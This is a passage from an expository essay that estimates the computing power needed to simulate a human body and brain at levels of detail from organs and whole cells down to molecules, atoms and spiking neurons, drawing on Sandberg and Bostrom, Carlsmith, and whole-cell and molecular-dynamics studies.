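Organ models leave out almost everything that happens inside a cell. The heart cells in Cardioid have a voltage and channels that open and close, but they don't burn sugar, make proteins or divide. A program that predicts how a drug poisons the liver needs some of that chemistry, and one that simulates every molecule needs all of it. In both cases the counting rule starts with an inventory of the body.

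### How many cells and atoms there are

*Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells* (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016) estimates that a 70-kilogram man has 30 trillion human cells. An earlier estimate was 37 trillion, with a standard deviation of 8 trillion. *The human cell count and size distribution* (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) covers about 400 cell types in 60 tissues and gives a total of about 36 trillion. Of these, 29 trillion are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus, and about 7 trillion are nucleated cells. The same paper estimates 28 trillion cells for a 60-kilogram woman and 17 trillion for a ten-year-old child.

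Sender and his coauthors calculated an uncertainty of only 2% in the total, because most of the body's cells are red blood cells, which doctors count very accurately. They warn that 2% may be too low. Counts of the other cells are much less certain. Sender's team cut the combined count of three cell types from 7.5 trillion to 0.9 trillion, partly because newer evidence indicated that the brain has one glial (supporting) cell per neuron instead of ten. Hatton and colleagues then raised the usual figure for lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, about fourfold. They report that studies of the same cell type sometimes disagree by a factor of 20, though two to four is more common.

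If computing power grows tenfold every 6.6 years, the difference between 30 and 36 trillion cells moves the forecast date by only about six months.

The number of atoms is easier to estimate. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives about 7 × 10²⁷ for a human body, 87% of them hydrogen or oxygen. He states no error range, but the figure is easy to check: 70 kilograms of pure water would contain 7.0 × 10²⁷ atoms. A body isn't pure water, but it is close enough for this estimate, so the count depends more on a person's weight than on their body's chemistry.

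### What a whole-cell model tracks

A whole-cell model keeps an inventory of a cell's molecules. Suppose a cell copies a certain gene into messenger RNA (mRNA, the working copy from which it makes a protein) about once every 300 seconds. At each one-second time step, the program draws a random number that gives the gene a 1 in 300 chance of being copied. If the gene is copied, the program adds one mRNA to the inventory and subtracts the building blocks and energy used to make it. The program also simulates the mRNA producing proteins and eventually breaking down. It does this for every gene, and it simulates the reactions that turn food into building blocks.

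Jonathan Karr and colleagues published the first such model in 2012, for *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* calls it the first that could reasonably claim to cover nearly all the molecules in an organism. The model has 1,900 parameters, drawn from more than 900 publications. It divides the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as metabolism and DNA repair, and represents each with the type of mathematics that suits it. The processes run separately for one simulated second, then exchange results through 16 shared groups of data, including the numbers of each protein and the positions of proteins attached to the DNA.

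Published running times for this model differ. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports that simulating one life cycle takes about a day on a single processor core. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* reports 10 hours on a cluster of 128 cores. The two figures roughly agree if the cluster simulated many cells at once, one per core. If all 128 cores worked on one cell, the second figure implies about 50 times as much computing as the first. The real cell takes about 10 hours to divide, so a simulation that takes a day on one core is about 2.4 times slower than real time. A core can do perhaps 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so by the single-core figure, simulating one bacterium in real time would take at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

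That takes little computing power partly because the model mostly treats the cell as a well-stirred tank, in which any molecule can react with any other. In a real cell, a ribosome (the machine that makes proteins) has to meet an mRNA before it can read it. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that tracks where molecules are. The simulated cell is JCVI-syn3A, a *Mycoplasma* that the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to 493 genes. The simulation covers the whole cycle of about 100 minutes, during which the cell grows, copies its chromosome and divides. It treats the chromosome as a long chain that is constantly jostled at random, and the cell grows as new lipids and proteins enter the membrane.

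The model reproduces the measured lifetimes of mRNA, the number of ribosomes, and the ratio of early-copied to late-copied DNA. According to R&D World, the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one. This agreement on timing is weaker evidence for the model than its match to many different measurements at once, because Thornburg's team used imaging data to constrain the cell's growth. The runs also differ from each other, as real cells do, because many of the events are random.

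The team ran the simulation on the Delta supercomputer (University of Illinois, *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, 2026). Each of the 50 simulated cells took four to six days on two graphics processors. One processor handled only the chromosome, which had nearly doubled the running time when a single processor did everything. The simulations ran 55 to 80 times slower than real time. If each processor peaked at 10¹³ FLOP/s, simulating one bacterium in real time would take at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

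This is nearly 100,000 times the figure for the well-stirred model, even though the two organisms are close relatives with similar numbers of genes. Some of the gap probably comes from graphics processors running below their peak speed. Much of the rest comes from tracking molecules as they move through space. Lattice Microbes, the software the Illinois group developed for this, uses time steps of around a microsecond instead of a second.

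### From one bacterium to a body

The crudest way to scale up is to assume that simulating a human cell takes as much computing power as simulating a bacterium. With 3.6 × 10¹³ cells, a whole body would need about 9 × 10²³ FLOP/s under the well-stirred model and about 6 × 10²⁸ under the spatial model. Leaving out red blood cells and platelets, which have no genes to read, would cut either figure by a factor of five.

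But human cells are much larger than JCVI-syn3A. *Quantitative Aspects of the Human Cell Proteome* gives a typical cell with a nucleus a volume of 2,000 to 4,000 cubic micrometres. JCVI-syn3A, the minimal cell, is 0.4 micrometres across and has a volume of about 0.03 cubic micrometres, so a human cell could hold some 60,000 to 120,000 of them. Skeletal muscle fibres make up about half of the body's 45 kilograms of cell mass but fewer than 0.002% of the cells with nuclei, so assuming that every cell needs the same computing power greatly underestimates what muscle needs. Scaling by volume avoids this. The body's cells have the same total volume as about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ minimal cells, which at 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would take 2 × 10³³ FLOP/s to simulate.

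The two bacterial models give answers nine orders of magnitude apart, depending on whether the model includes the positions of molecules and whether one scales by number or by volume. None of the three figures deserves much trust, because human cells differ from bacteria in more than size.

A human cell is divided into compartments. Mitochondria, for example, are the compartments that supply it with energy, and human cells often have hundreds of them. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (Westendorp, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) describes a molecular model of a single mitochondrion from a mouse neuron. It is 796 nanometres long, about twice the diameter of the minimal cell. In the model, the innermost space contains nine times as much protein per litre as the space between the membranes. A simulation that treats the cell as a well-stirred tank would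 average these concentrations together.

Molecules also take longer to spread through a bigger cell. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a molecule takes about 2,500 times as long to cross a cell 20 micrometres wide as one 0.4 micrometres wide. A protein may spread throughout the small cell before anything else has changed, while a signal at one end of the large cell may be over before any of its molecules reach the other end.

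Human cells also depend on each other. A liver cell responds to hormones, to the blood and to contact with its neighbours, none of which a simulation of a lone bacterium in a fixed broth has to include. A human cell also has around 20,000 genes that code for proteins, many of them regulated in complex ways. Even for the minimal cell, *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) lists 91 genes with no known function. Modellers could spend decades measuring parameters for one type of human cell, and there are about 400 types.

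Some differences between human cells and JCVI-syn3A would reduce the computing power needed. JCVI-syn3A divides about every 100 minutes, while most cells in an adult human rarely divide, so the program could usually skip simulating chromosome copying, which occupied one of the two processors. A fat cell at rest might need only occasional updates. Nobody has timed a comparable model of a human cell, so it is unclear whether these savings would outweigh the differences that add work. *Recent Progress in Modeling and Simulation of Biomolecular Crowding and Condensation*, a 2024 review, found that structural models of entire cells still mostly covered bacteria and similar organisms.

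The minimal cell is a poor match even for the bacteria in a human body, because an average gut bacterium weighs well over 100 times as much as JCVI-syn3A. Sender and colleagues estimate that the body contains 3.8 × 10¹³ bacteria, about as many as its human cells, with a combined weight of 0.2 kilograms. A drug simulation might need to include gut bacteria because they break down some medicines, but a simulated body that only has to support a brain could probably replace them with a few chemical inputs.

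### Moving atoms, two femtoseconds at a time

All these models rely on measured reaction rates. A program can avoid the rates by calculating how the atoms push and pull on each other, a method called molecular dynamics. Adams, Batson and colleagues (2021), in *The Anton 3 ASIC*, describe the procedure. The program treats every atom as a point with a mass, calculates the force on each one from the current positions, changes the velocities accordingly, moves the atoms, and starts again. In its simplest form, for an atom of mass m under a force F:

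new velocity = old velocity + (F / m) × Δt

new position = old position + new velocity × Δt

where Δt is the time step.

The force has several parts. Chemical bonds act like springs. If a bond's resting length is r₀ and its present length is r, its energy is k(r − r₀)², where k measures the bond's stiffness, so a stretched bond pulls its two atoms together. Similar terms give the energy needed to bend the angles between bonds and to twist chains of atoms. Atoms that share no bond repel each other when very close and attract each other weakly when a little further apart. Charged atoms also attract or repel each other over long distances.

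A program can't ignore the forces between distant charged atoms, because the force between two charges falls with the square of the distance, while the number of atoms within that distance grows with the cube. Programs therefore calculate the forces between near neighbours pair by pair and use a combined method that takes fewer operations for the rest. *Biomolecular interactions modulate macromolecular structure and dynamics* (2016) simulated bacterial cytoplasm, the crowded fluid inside the cell, with 103 million atoms in a cube 100 nanometres wide, or about 100 per cubic nanometre. At that density, an atom has over 400 others within one nanometre. If each pair is counted once and takes 50 FLOP, a single step takes about 10,000 FLOP per atom.

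The time step has to be tiny because atoms are light and fast. At body temperature, a hydrogen atom moves at roughly 2,800 metres a second. In two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), it travels about 6% of the length of its bond to an oxygen atom. With a step ten times longer, it would travel more than half that length before the program recalculated the forces, and the simulated molecule would soon fly apart. At two femtoseconds a step, simulating one second takes 5 × 10¹⁴ steps.

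### The largest and fastest runs

Simulations tend to be either large or long. The 2016 cytoplasm simulation covered 20 nanoseconds. In 2023, Stevens's group assembled a molecular model of the complete JCVI-syn3A cell, with 60,887 dissolved proteins, 503 ribosomes, the chromosome, the membrane and the surrounding water. To reduce the computation, they combined up to four heavy atoms and their hydrogens into a single bead, so the model has 561 million beads instead of more than six billion atoms. At the time of publication they could not set the model in motion, because their usual software had trouble with a system that big.

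In 2026, Westendorp and colleagues simulated one nanosecond of a version of the cell with half the diameter, using 87 million beads, equivalent to about a billion atoms. They wanted only to show that the model was stable, so the run doesn't show how much the largest computers can do. Stevens and colleagues hoped to simulate the full-sized cell for 10 to 100 microseconds on existing machines. The cell's life cycle is over 60 million times longer than 100 microseconds.

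The machine best known for speed is Anton 3, which the company D. E. Shaw Research designed only for molecular dynamics. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) reports that 512 of the machine's processors simulate a million atoms at 100 microseconds per day, over 100 times faster than any other supercomputer then available. This is still 864 million times slower than real time. At full size the machine can hold about 56 million atoms, while a typical human cell has around 300 trillion.

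More processors would allow a simulation to include more atoms, but wouldn't make it run in real time. Each step needs the positions from the previous one, so the steps must run in order. Anton 3 takes about 1.7 microseconds per step. Real time would require a step every two femtoseconds, and one tick of Anton 3's 2.8-gigahertz clock lasts 180,000 times as long as that. Light travels only 0.6 micrometres in two femtoseconds, so processors further apart than that could not exchange positions in time. HARVEY's blood flow simulation faced the same obstacle, but it is about 500 million times worse for molecules.

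The beads help somewhat. Stevens's group estimates that they reduce the computation by a factor of about 1,000, partly because there are fewer particles and partly because the forces are smoother. But the simulated proteins can't refold parts of their structure as real ones do.

Neither the bead model nor ordinary molecular dynamics can simulate chemical reactions, because the springs that represent bonds never break and no new ones form. A body simulated this way could not digest food or copy its DNA. Stevens and colleagues suggest coupling their model to one like Thornburg's, which simulates reactions using their measured rates. The alternative is to calculate what the electrons do. insideHPC's *Exascale* (2024) describes a simulation of just over two million electrons on the supercomputer Frontier. Oak Ridge National Laboratory called the simulation the first of its kind to exceed 10¹⁸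 FLOP/s. A cube of water 18 nanometres wide contains about two million electrons.

### The molecular requirement

For a brain at level 10, which follows single molecules, Sandberg and Bostrom multiply 10²⁵ molecules by 10³ FLOP per update and 10¹⁵ updates a second, which gives 10⁴³ FLOP/s. A 70-kilogram body has about 50 times the mass of a brain and roughly the same number of molecules per kilogram, so the same method gives 5 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s.

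Counting atoms gives a higher answer:

7 × 10²⁷ atoms × 10⁴ FLOP × 5 × 10¹⁴ steps a second = 3.5 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP/s

This is 70 times as much. Part of the difference is that 10²⁵ molecules is a low count for a brain, since 1.4 kilograms of water contain nearly five times as many. Each water molecule also has three atoms with separate forces, and an atom with 400 neighbours needs more than 10³ FLOP. Given how rough the inputs are, two estimates within a factor of 100 agree fairly well.

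| Level of detail for the whole body | How the figure is scaled | Requirement (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Organs, electrical activity only | heart simulation, by mass | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Cells as well-stirred tanks | one *M. genitalium* per cell | 9 × 10²³ |
| Cells with molecules in position | one JCVI-syn3A per cell | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| Cells with molecules in position | JCVI-syn3A, by volume | 2 × 10³³ |
| Single molecules | brain estimate, by mass | 5 × 10⁴⁴ |
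| Single atoms | atom count | 3.5 × 10⁴⁶ |

At the molecular level, simulating the whole body takes 50 times as much computing power as simulating the brain alone. People sometimes object that brain-only estimates leave out the rest of the body, but including it would delay a forecast by about 11 years at Moore's Law's usual pace. Simulating molecules instead of organs raises the requirement by 26 orders of magnitude, a delay of more than 170 years at the same pace. The factor of 50 is also close to a worst case, because it assumes that a kilogram of fat needs as much computing power as a kilogram of brain. That is true if the program follows every molecule, but not if it follows electrical signals.

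Forecasts of when simulation at this level will be possible are very sensitive to the trend they assume. Around 2016, the blogger rbharath estimated in *The Ferocious Complexity Of The Cell* when scientists would be able to simulate a human sperm cell atom by atom. He reckoned that molecular simulations had grown ten-trillion-fold in fifty years, counting both the number of atoms and the length of time they covered. A sperm cell would need ten million times more atoms than the simulations of the day. The simulation would also have to cover about ten million times as much time to reach eight hours, his figure for a cell division, although sperm don't divide. Together these require a hundred-trillion-fold increase, and he concluded that the goal was at least 50 years away.

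His past trend is a factor of ten about every four years, much faster than Moore's Law alone, because better algorithms contributed too. At 6.6 years per factor of ten, the same fourteen factors of ten would take over 90 years. He also seems to have counted each water molecule as a single atom, which makes his atom count for the cell three times too low, but correcting this shifts the date very little. More importantly, he asked when such a simulation would be possible at any speed, whereas a real-time simulation would have to cover the eight hours in eight hours of computing.

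### Cheaper substitutes

Every estimate so far assumes that the program does all the arithmetic its level of detail implies. A surrogate model might skip most of it. A protein may take a millisecond to change shape, which is 5 × 10¹¹ time steps, and in nearly all of them its atoms just vibrate in place. BioEmu, a neural network from Microsoft Research, generates the shapes directly. It was trained on molecular dynamics runs and experimental data to produce each shape about as often as a real protein would adopt it. The shapes are useful for designing drugs, but they come without timing. Simulating a cell over time also requires knowing how soon one shape turns into another and what happens when the protein bumps into something.

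Several groups are trying to do something similar for entire cells, under the name "virtual cell". *Modeling cellular diversity*, from the research organisation Biohub, describes a generative model that predicts which genes a cell will switch on or off after a treatment. Biohub tested it on more than 1.2 million immune cells exposed to 90 signalling proteins, and on cell lines in which experimenters had disabled chosen genes. Biohub reports that the model made realistic predictions for combinations of cell and treatment that were not in its training data.

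This doesn't give a speed-up, because the model learned from measurements of real cells and there is no slower simulation to compare it with. It also doesn't replace Thornburg's model, because it predicts gene activity after a treatment rather than calculating the state of the cell from one second to the next. In *Virtual cells*, Srivatsan, a biologist at the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, complains that the term "virtual cell" has been more successful than any result so far, and that researchers don't agree on what a model of a cell's function should represent.

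Still, surrogates make it very hard to say how low the requirement might go. If a network could advance a human cell by one second with 10,000 FLOP, simulating all the cells in a body would take only 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, less than the organ figure in the table. At 10⁹ FLOP per cell, it would take 3.6 × 10²² FLOP/s. Both per-cell figures are guesses, and nothing known about cells rules out either.

Building such a network might be harder than running it. A surrogate has to be trained on examples from the detailed simulation it imitates, and no such simulation of a human cell exists. Each simulated cell would also take its inputs from neighbouring surrogates, so small errors could push a whole tissue into conditions absent from the training data. Surrogates for separate parts of a cell might be easier to build, but they would work only if the parts act independently, and Stevens and colleagues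 point out that testing this requires simulating the complete cell as well.

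## Counting the operations for neurons and synapses

Most published estimates cover only the brain, which has about 86 billion signalling cells, or neurons, usually rounded to 10¹¹. A neuron maintains a voltage across its membrane by pumping charged atoms through it. When incoming signals push this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. This jump, called a spike, travels along a fibre, the axon, to synapses with other neurons, where it can release chemicals (neurotransmitters), mostly onto those neurons' branches (dendrites). An arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that modellers call the synapse's weight, which changes with experience.

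A simulation has to work out when each neuron fires and deliver its spikes through the synapses. A human brain has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in total. Models described as human-sized may have fewer. *CerebroSim* (2026) cites one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, about half the low end of that range.

### What one neuron costs

The common model that needs the least computation is integrate-and-fire. At each step the program subtracts some of the voltage as leakage, adds the weights of any incoming spikes, and checks the voltage against a threshold. Suppose a neuron is 10 millivolts above its resting voltage and loses a twentieth of that each millisecond. If three spikes arrive, each with a weight of 2 millivolts, the new voltage is 10 − 0.5 + 6 = 15.5 millivolts. If the threshold is 15, the neuron fires and the program resets its voltage to zero.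 In a 2004 comparison of neuron models, Eugene Izhikevich estimated that integrate-and-fire takes about 5 FLOP per simulated millisecond.

Many real neurons fire quickly when a steady stimulus begins and then slow down, which the basic integrate-and-fire model can't reproduce. Izhikevich's own model adds a second variable, u, that tracks the cell's recovery:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I, with du/dt = a(bv − u)

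Here v is the voltage in millivolts, I is the input, and a and b determine how u follows the voltage. When v reaches its peak, the program resets it and increases u, which delays the next spike. Simulating one millisecond takes 13 FLOP.

The Hodgkin-Huxley model, published in 1952, calculates the currents that produce the spike:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are a sodium current, a potassium current and a leak. Each g is the current's maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, with exponentials that take about ten operations apiece. Izhikevich counted 120 FLOP for every 0.1 milliseconds.

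All three are point-neuron models. A compartment model solves equations like these in each piece of the cell and adds the currents between neighbouring pieces. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, modellers usually make the pieces short enough that the voltage differs by only about 5% between neighbours, which means ten micrometres or less in heavily branched dendrites. They suggest roughly one compartment per synapse, or 10,000 per neuron.

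| Model | FLOP per millisecond | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5,000 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 1.2 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

Izhikevich credits his own model with 21 biological features, Hodgkin-Huxley with 19 and integrate-and-fire with 3. His model therefore appears efficient, since it needs only about a hundredth as many operations as Hodgkin-Huxley. But he was scoring his own work, and the scores measure which patterns a model can produce, not whether it fires when a particular living cell would. His operation counts also leave out the synapses, which have to be counted separately.

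### The 2008 estimates for a whole brain

Sandberg and Bostrom applied the counting rule to a human brain at each of their levels of detail. Their figures from population models to protein complexes are:

| Level | Things tracked | FLOP per update | Updates per second | Printed total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
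| 5. Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolites | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteins | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Location of protein complexes | 10²¹ states | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |

For metabolites, they assume 100 substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments:

10¹⁸ concentrations × 10³ FLOP × 10⁴ updates a second = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

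The same multiplication for spiking networks doesn't give the printed answer:

10¹⁵ connections × 10 FLOP × 10³ updates a second = 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The published figure of 10¹⁸ is therefore too low by a factor of ten, given its inputs. Joseph Carlsmith noticed this in 2020, but people still quote 10¹⁸.

The electrophysiology row is off in the other direction. The original table lists 1,000 FLOP *per millisecond* for each compartment, so 10¹⁵ compartments need 10²¹ FLOP/s. The printed 10²² is right only if a compartment needs 1,000 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds, about eight times Izhikevich's figure for Hodgkin-Huxley. In a bigger error, an appendix to the same work multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10,000 compartments by 1,200 FLOP to get 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, apparently because Izhikevich's figure per millisecond was taken as a figure per second. The correct rate is 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, as in the table of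 neuron models.

These corrections matter for anyone choosing between the two levels. By the printed figures, simulating electrophysiology takes 10,000 times as much computing power as simulating spiking networks, but the corrected figures of 10²¹ and 10¹⁹ reduce that factor to 100.

### Every time step, or only when a spike arrives

The figure in the spiking-network row is also for a program that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, even when the synapse is idle. Most synapses are idle almost all the time, so a program that could skip the idle ones would need far less computing power to run the same biological model.

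Take 10¹⁵ synapses that need 10 FLOP per update:

| When the program updates a synapse | Updates per synapse per second | FLOP/s for all synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Every 0.1 milliseconds | 10,000 | 10²⁰ |
| Every millisecond | 1,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| When a spike arrives, once a second on average | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| When a spike arrives, once every ten seconds | 0.1 | 10¹⁵ |

Counting operations by spike instead of by 0.1-millisecond update reduces the total by four or five orders of magnitude. In general, the reduction is a factor of 1/(F × dt), where F is the number of spikes per second and dt is the time step in seconds.

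The neurons still need regular updates, since any of them might reach its threshold. With the Izhikevich model, these updates add 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At one spike a second, the total is therefore about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the overall saving is a factor of nearly 9,000. At one spike every ten seconds, the neurons would take more arithmetic than the synapses.

Updating neurons only when a spike arrives wouldn't help much. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second, gets 10,000 spikes a second, so it would need as many updates as it does with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom accordingly found that, for such networks, programs that update neurons this way are about as fast as time-driven ones, which update them at every time step. But the time-driven program they compared already handled synapses only when spikes arrived. Their table for the whole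 brain doesn't include the saving from handling synapses this way.

A program can skip idle synapses if it can calculate afterwards how they changed in the meantime. Suppose a spike uses up a third of a synapse's neurotransmitter, and the shortage then shrinks exponentially with a time constant of half a second. If the next spike arrives one second later, the remaining shortage is one third × e⁻², or about 4.5%. The program can calculate this in one step and get practically the same answer as it would from 10,000 small steps.

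The shortcut fails if something other than spikes keeps changing the synapse. In detailed models, the voltage and calcium near a synapse affect its weight, and both respond to activity at neighbouring synapses. The program then has to update the synapse regularly again, though perhaps not every 0.1 milliseconds. So a low estimate based on spikes depends on the biological assumption that synapses do nothing unpredictable between spikes.

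Authors don't always make clear whether they count one FLOP every time a neuron or connection could fire, or only when it does. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) mentions the first option, which gives a far larger number.

### Carlsmith's budget

The most thorough estimate based on spikes is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He wanted to know how much computing is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, and one of his approaches, the mechanistic method, is to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce that performance. He reasons that whatever goes on inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals it sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can leave the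 rest out. His sum is:

total = delivering spikes + firing decisions + learning + other signals

The number of spike deliveries per second depends on how often neurons fire. Many older estimates used around 100 spikes a second, which is far too high for an average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for only about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, so recordings can overstate average activity. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ deliveries a second for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

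In the simplest case, a delivery takes one FLOP, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. His high figure is 100 FLOP, which covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for the rise and fall of a synapse's current over about 20 milliseconds.

For firing decisions, the low figure assumes that each neuron applies a simple threshold rule every 10 milliseconds, using one FLOP each time. The high figure assumes a one-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron, which he considers more than enough.

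| Part of the budget | Low estimate (FLOP/s) | High estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering spikes | 10¹³ deliveries × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ deliveries × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ |
| Firing decisions | threshold rule: 10¹³ | Hodgkin-Huxley: 10¹⁷ |
| Learning | 1 FLOP per delivery: 10¹³ | 100 FLOP per delivery: 10¹⁷ |
| Other signals | small by comparison | small by comparison |

Learning is one of the least certain entries, because nobody knows what rule the brain uses. In a common family of models, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the spikes on both sides of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per change. Training an artificial neural network by the usual method, which works backwards from its errors, takes about twice as much computing as running it with fixed weights. A model by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several linked variables, some fast and some slow, so that new memories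 don't immediately overwrite old ones. Carlsmith estimates, very tentatively, that it needs 2 to 30 times as much computing as a model with one variable per synapse. Some learning methods used in engineering would need much more, but he found nobody who argued that the brain uses them.

Rounded to powers of ten, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His overall best guess of 10¹⁵, which also draws on other methods, has become a standard reference. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also counts synaptic events, but uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. These papers don't independently confirm his estimate, because they rely on the same approach. If synapses need regular updates between spikes, all the estimates are too low.

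Carlsmith's range estimates the compute needed to match the human brain at tasks, using the brain's parts as a guide. That is easier than copying a person, because a model could do every task a human can do and still have none of a particular person's memories, or make different mistakes.

Zanichelli and colleagues find that current brain models largely omit neuromodulators (chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole groups of neurons), and that researchers don't yet know how much glia, the brain's supporting cells, matter to its function. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation whose synapses never changed would be severely confused and unable to form lasting memories. Letting the synapses change might only double the arithmetic, if learning takes about as much computation in the brain as it does in artificial networks. It could also increase the memory required, which Zanichelli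 and colleagues consider a tighter limit than processing speed for brains of mammalian size.

### The case for more detail

Dendrites are the best reason to think that Carlsmith's range is too low. A point neuron just adds up its inputs, but a real dendrite can respond more strongly to several spikes that arrive close together on one branch than to the same spikes spread across many branches. Dendrites can also produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, published in 2017, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body.

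In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure this complexity by training artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed compartment model of one cortical neuron. A network with seven layers succeeded. Carlsmith calculates that running it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so a brain of 10¹¹ such neurons would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the voltage-dependent effect of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, which suggests that this effect is the source of the difficulty.

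The experiment is weaker evidence about real brains than it may seem. The network learned to imitate another model, and nobody could check that model against a living neuron's full range of behaviour, because no laboratory could record or control all of a neuron's synapses at once. The researchers thought a smaller network would probably be enough. They also required a close match to the cell's voltage and to the timing of each spike, which may be more than the rest of the brain needs. As a better test, they suggested teaching a real cortical neuron a task that supposedly takes a seven-layer network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be hard to explain with a simple model of the neuron.

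The network ran about 2,000 times faster than the compartment model it imitated. Carlsmith uses this speed-up to estimate that simulating every neuron with the original model would take 10²⁴ FLOP/s, and he marks the figure with a question mark. The doubt is warranted, because the figure comes from running times rather than counted operations and is nearly a thousand times the figure based on a 10,000-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron.

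Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, suggested a reason dendrites should add little computation. A dendrite is a branching tree, so it can't combine its inputs in more places than it has inputs. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a threshold-like function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own such function, raises the total to only 1,120. Even with one branch per input, the total rises about elevenfold.

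This argument works if the program updates every input at every step, but it largely fails if the program processes an input only when a spike arrives, as Carlsmith's budget assumes. With 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second, about one spike arrives per millisecond, so the point neuron needs 1 FLOP for the addition and 10 for the threshold. If the neuron also has 100 branches, each needing 10 FLOP for its function and 1 to pass on the result, it takes 1,111 FLOP per millisecond instead of 11, about a hundredfold increase. The program could avoid much of this by updating only the branches that have just received a spike, but then it would have to predict how the others change between spikes. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that a few extra compartments per neuron would be enough, in which case the increase is small under both ways of counting.

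Glia clearly do more than feed neurons, but they work slowly. A 2019 study of zebrafish found that star-shaped glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions are failing, and then trigger a change in its behaviour. A simulation without them would get that behaviour wrong. But the human brain has only about one glial cell per neuron, and the fastest known astrocyte responses come about 120 milliseconds after the neurons' activity. Many take seconds. If each of 10¹¹ glial cells needed 1,000 FLOP ten times a second, they would add 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, slightly less than the Izhikevich neurons. If astrocytes instead responded separately at every synapse they touch, 10¹⁵ contacts needing 10 FLOP each, ten times a second, would add 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

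Neuromodulators are slower still. A nerve ending may need to fire several hundred times to release one packet of neuropeptide, a type of molecule that spreads through the fluid between cells and acts on many of them. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* lists neuromodulators and glia among the additions that would raise the estimate by orders of magnitude. That could well be true of dendrites, but slow signals would add that much only if each update required very complicated calculations or there were a great many separate places to update.

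Simulating the chemistry inside each neuron could take much more computing power. Researchers have identified about 200 chemical species involved in changing synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom think many of them may be duplicates that make a few basic functions more reliable, and they expect a handful of variables per synapse to cover most of what experimenters observe. They also warn that a synapse can contain so few molecules that what happens depends on chance, which makes ordinary equations for concentrations unreliable.

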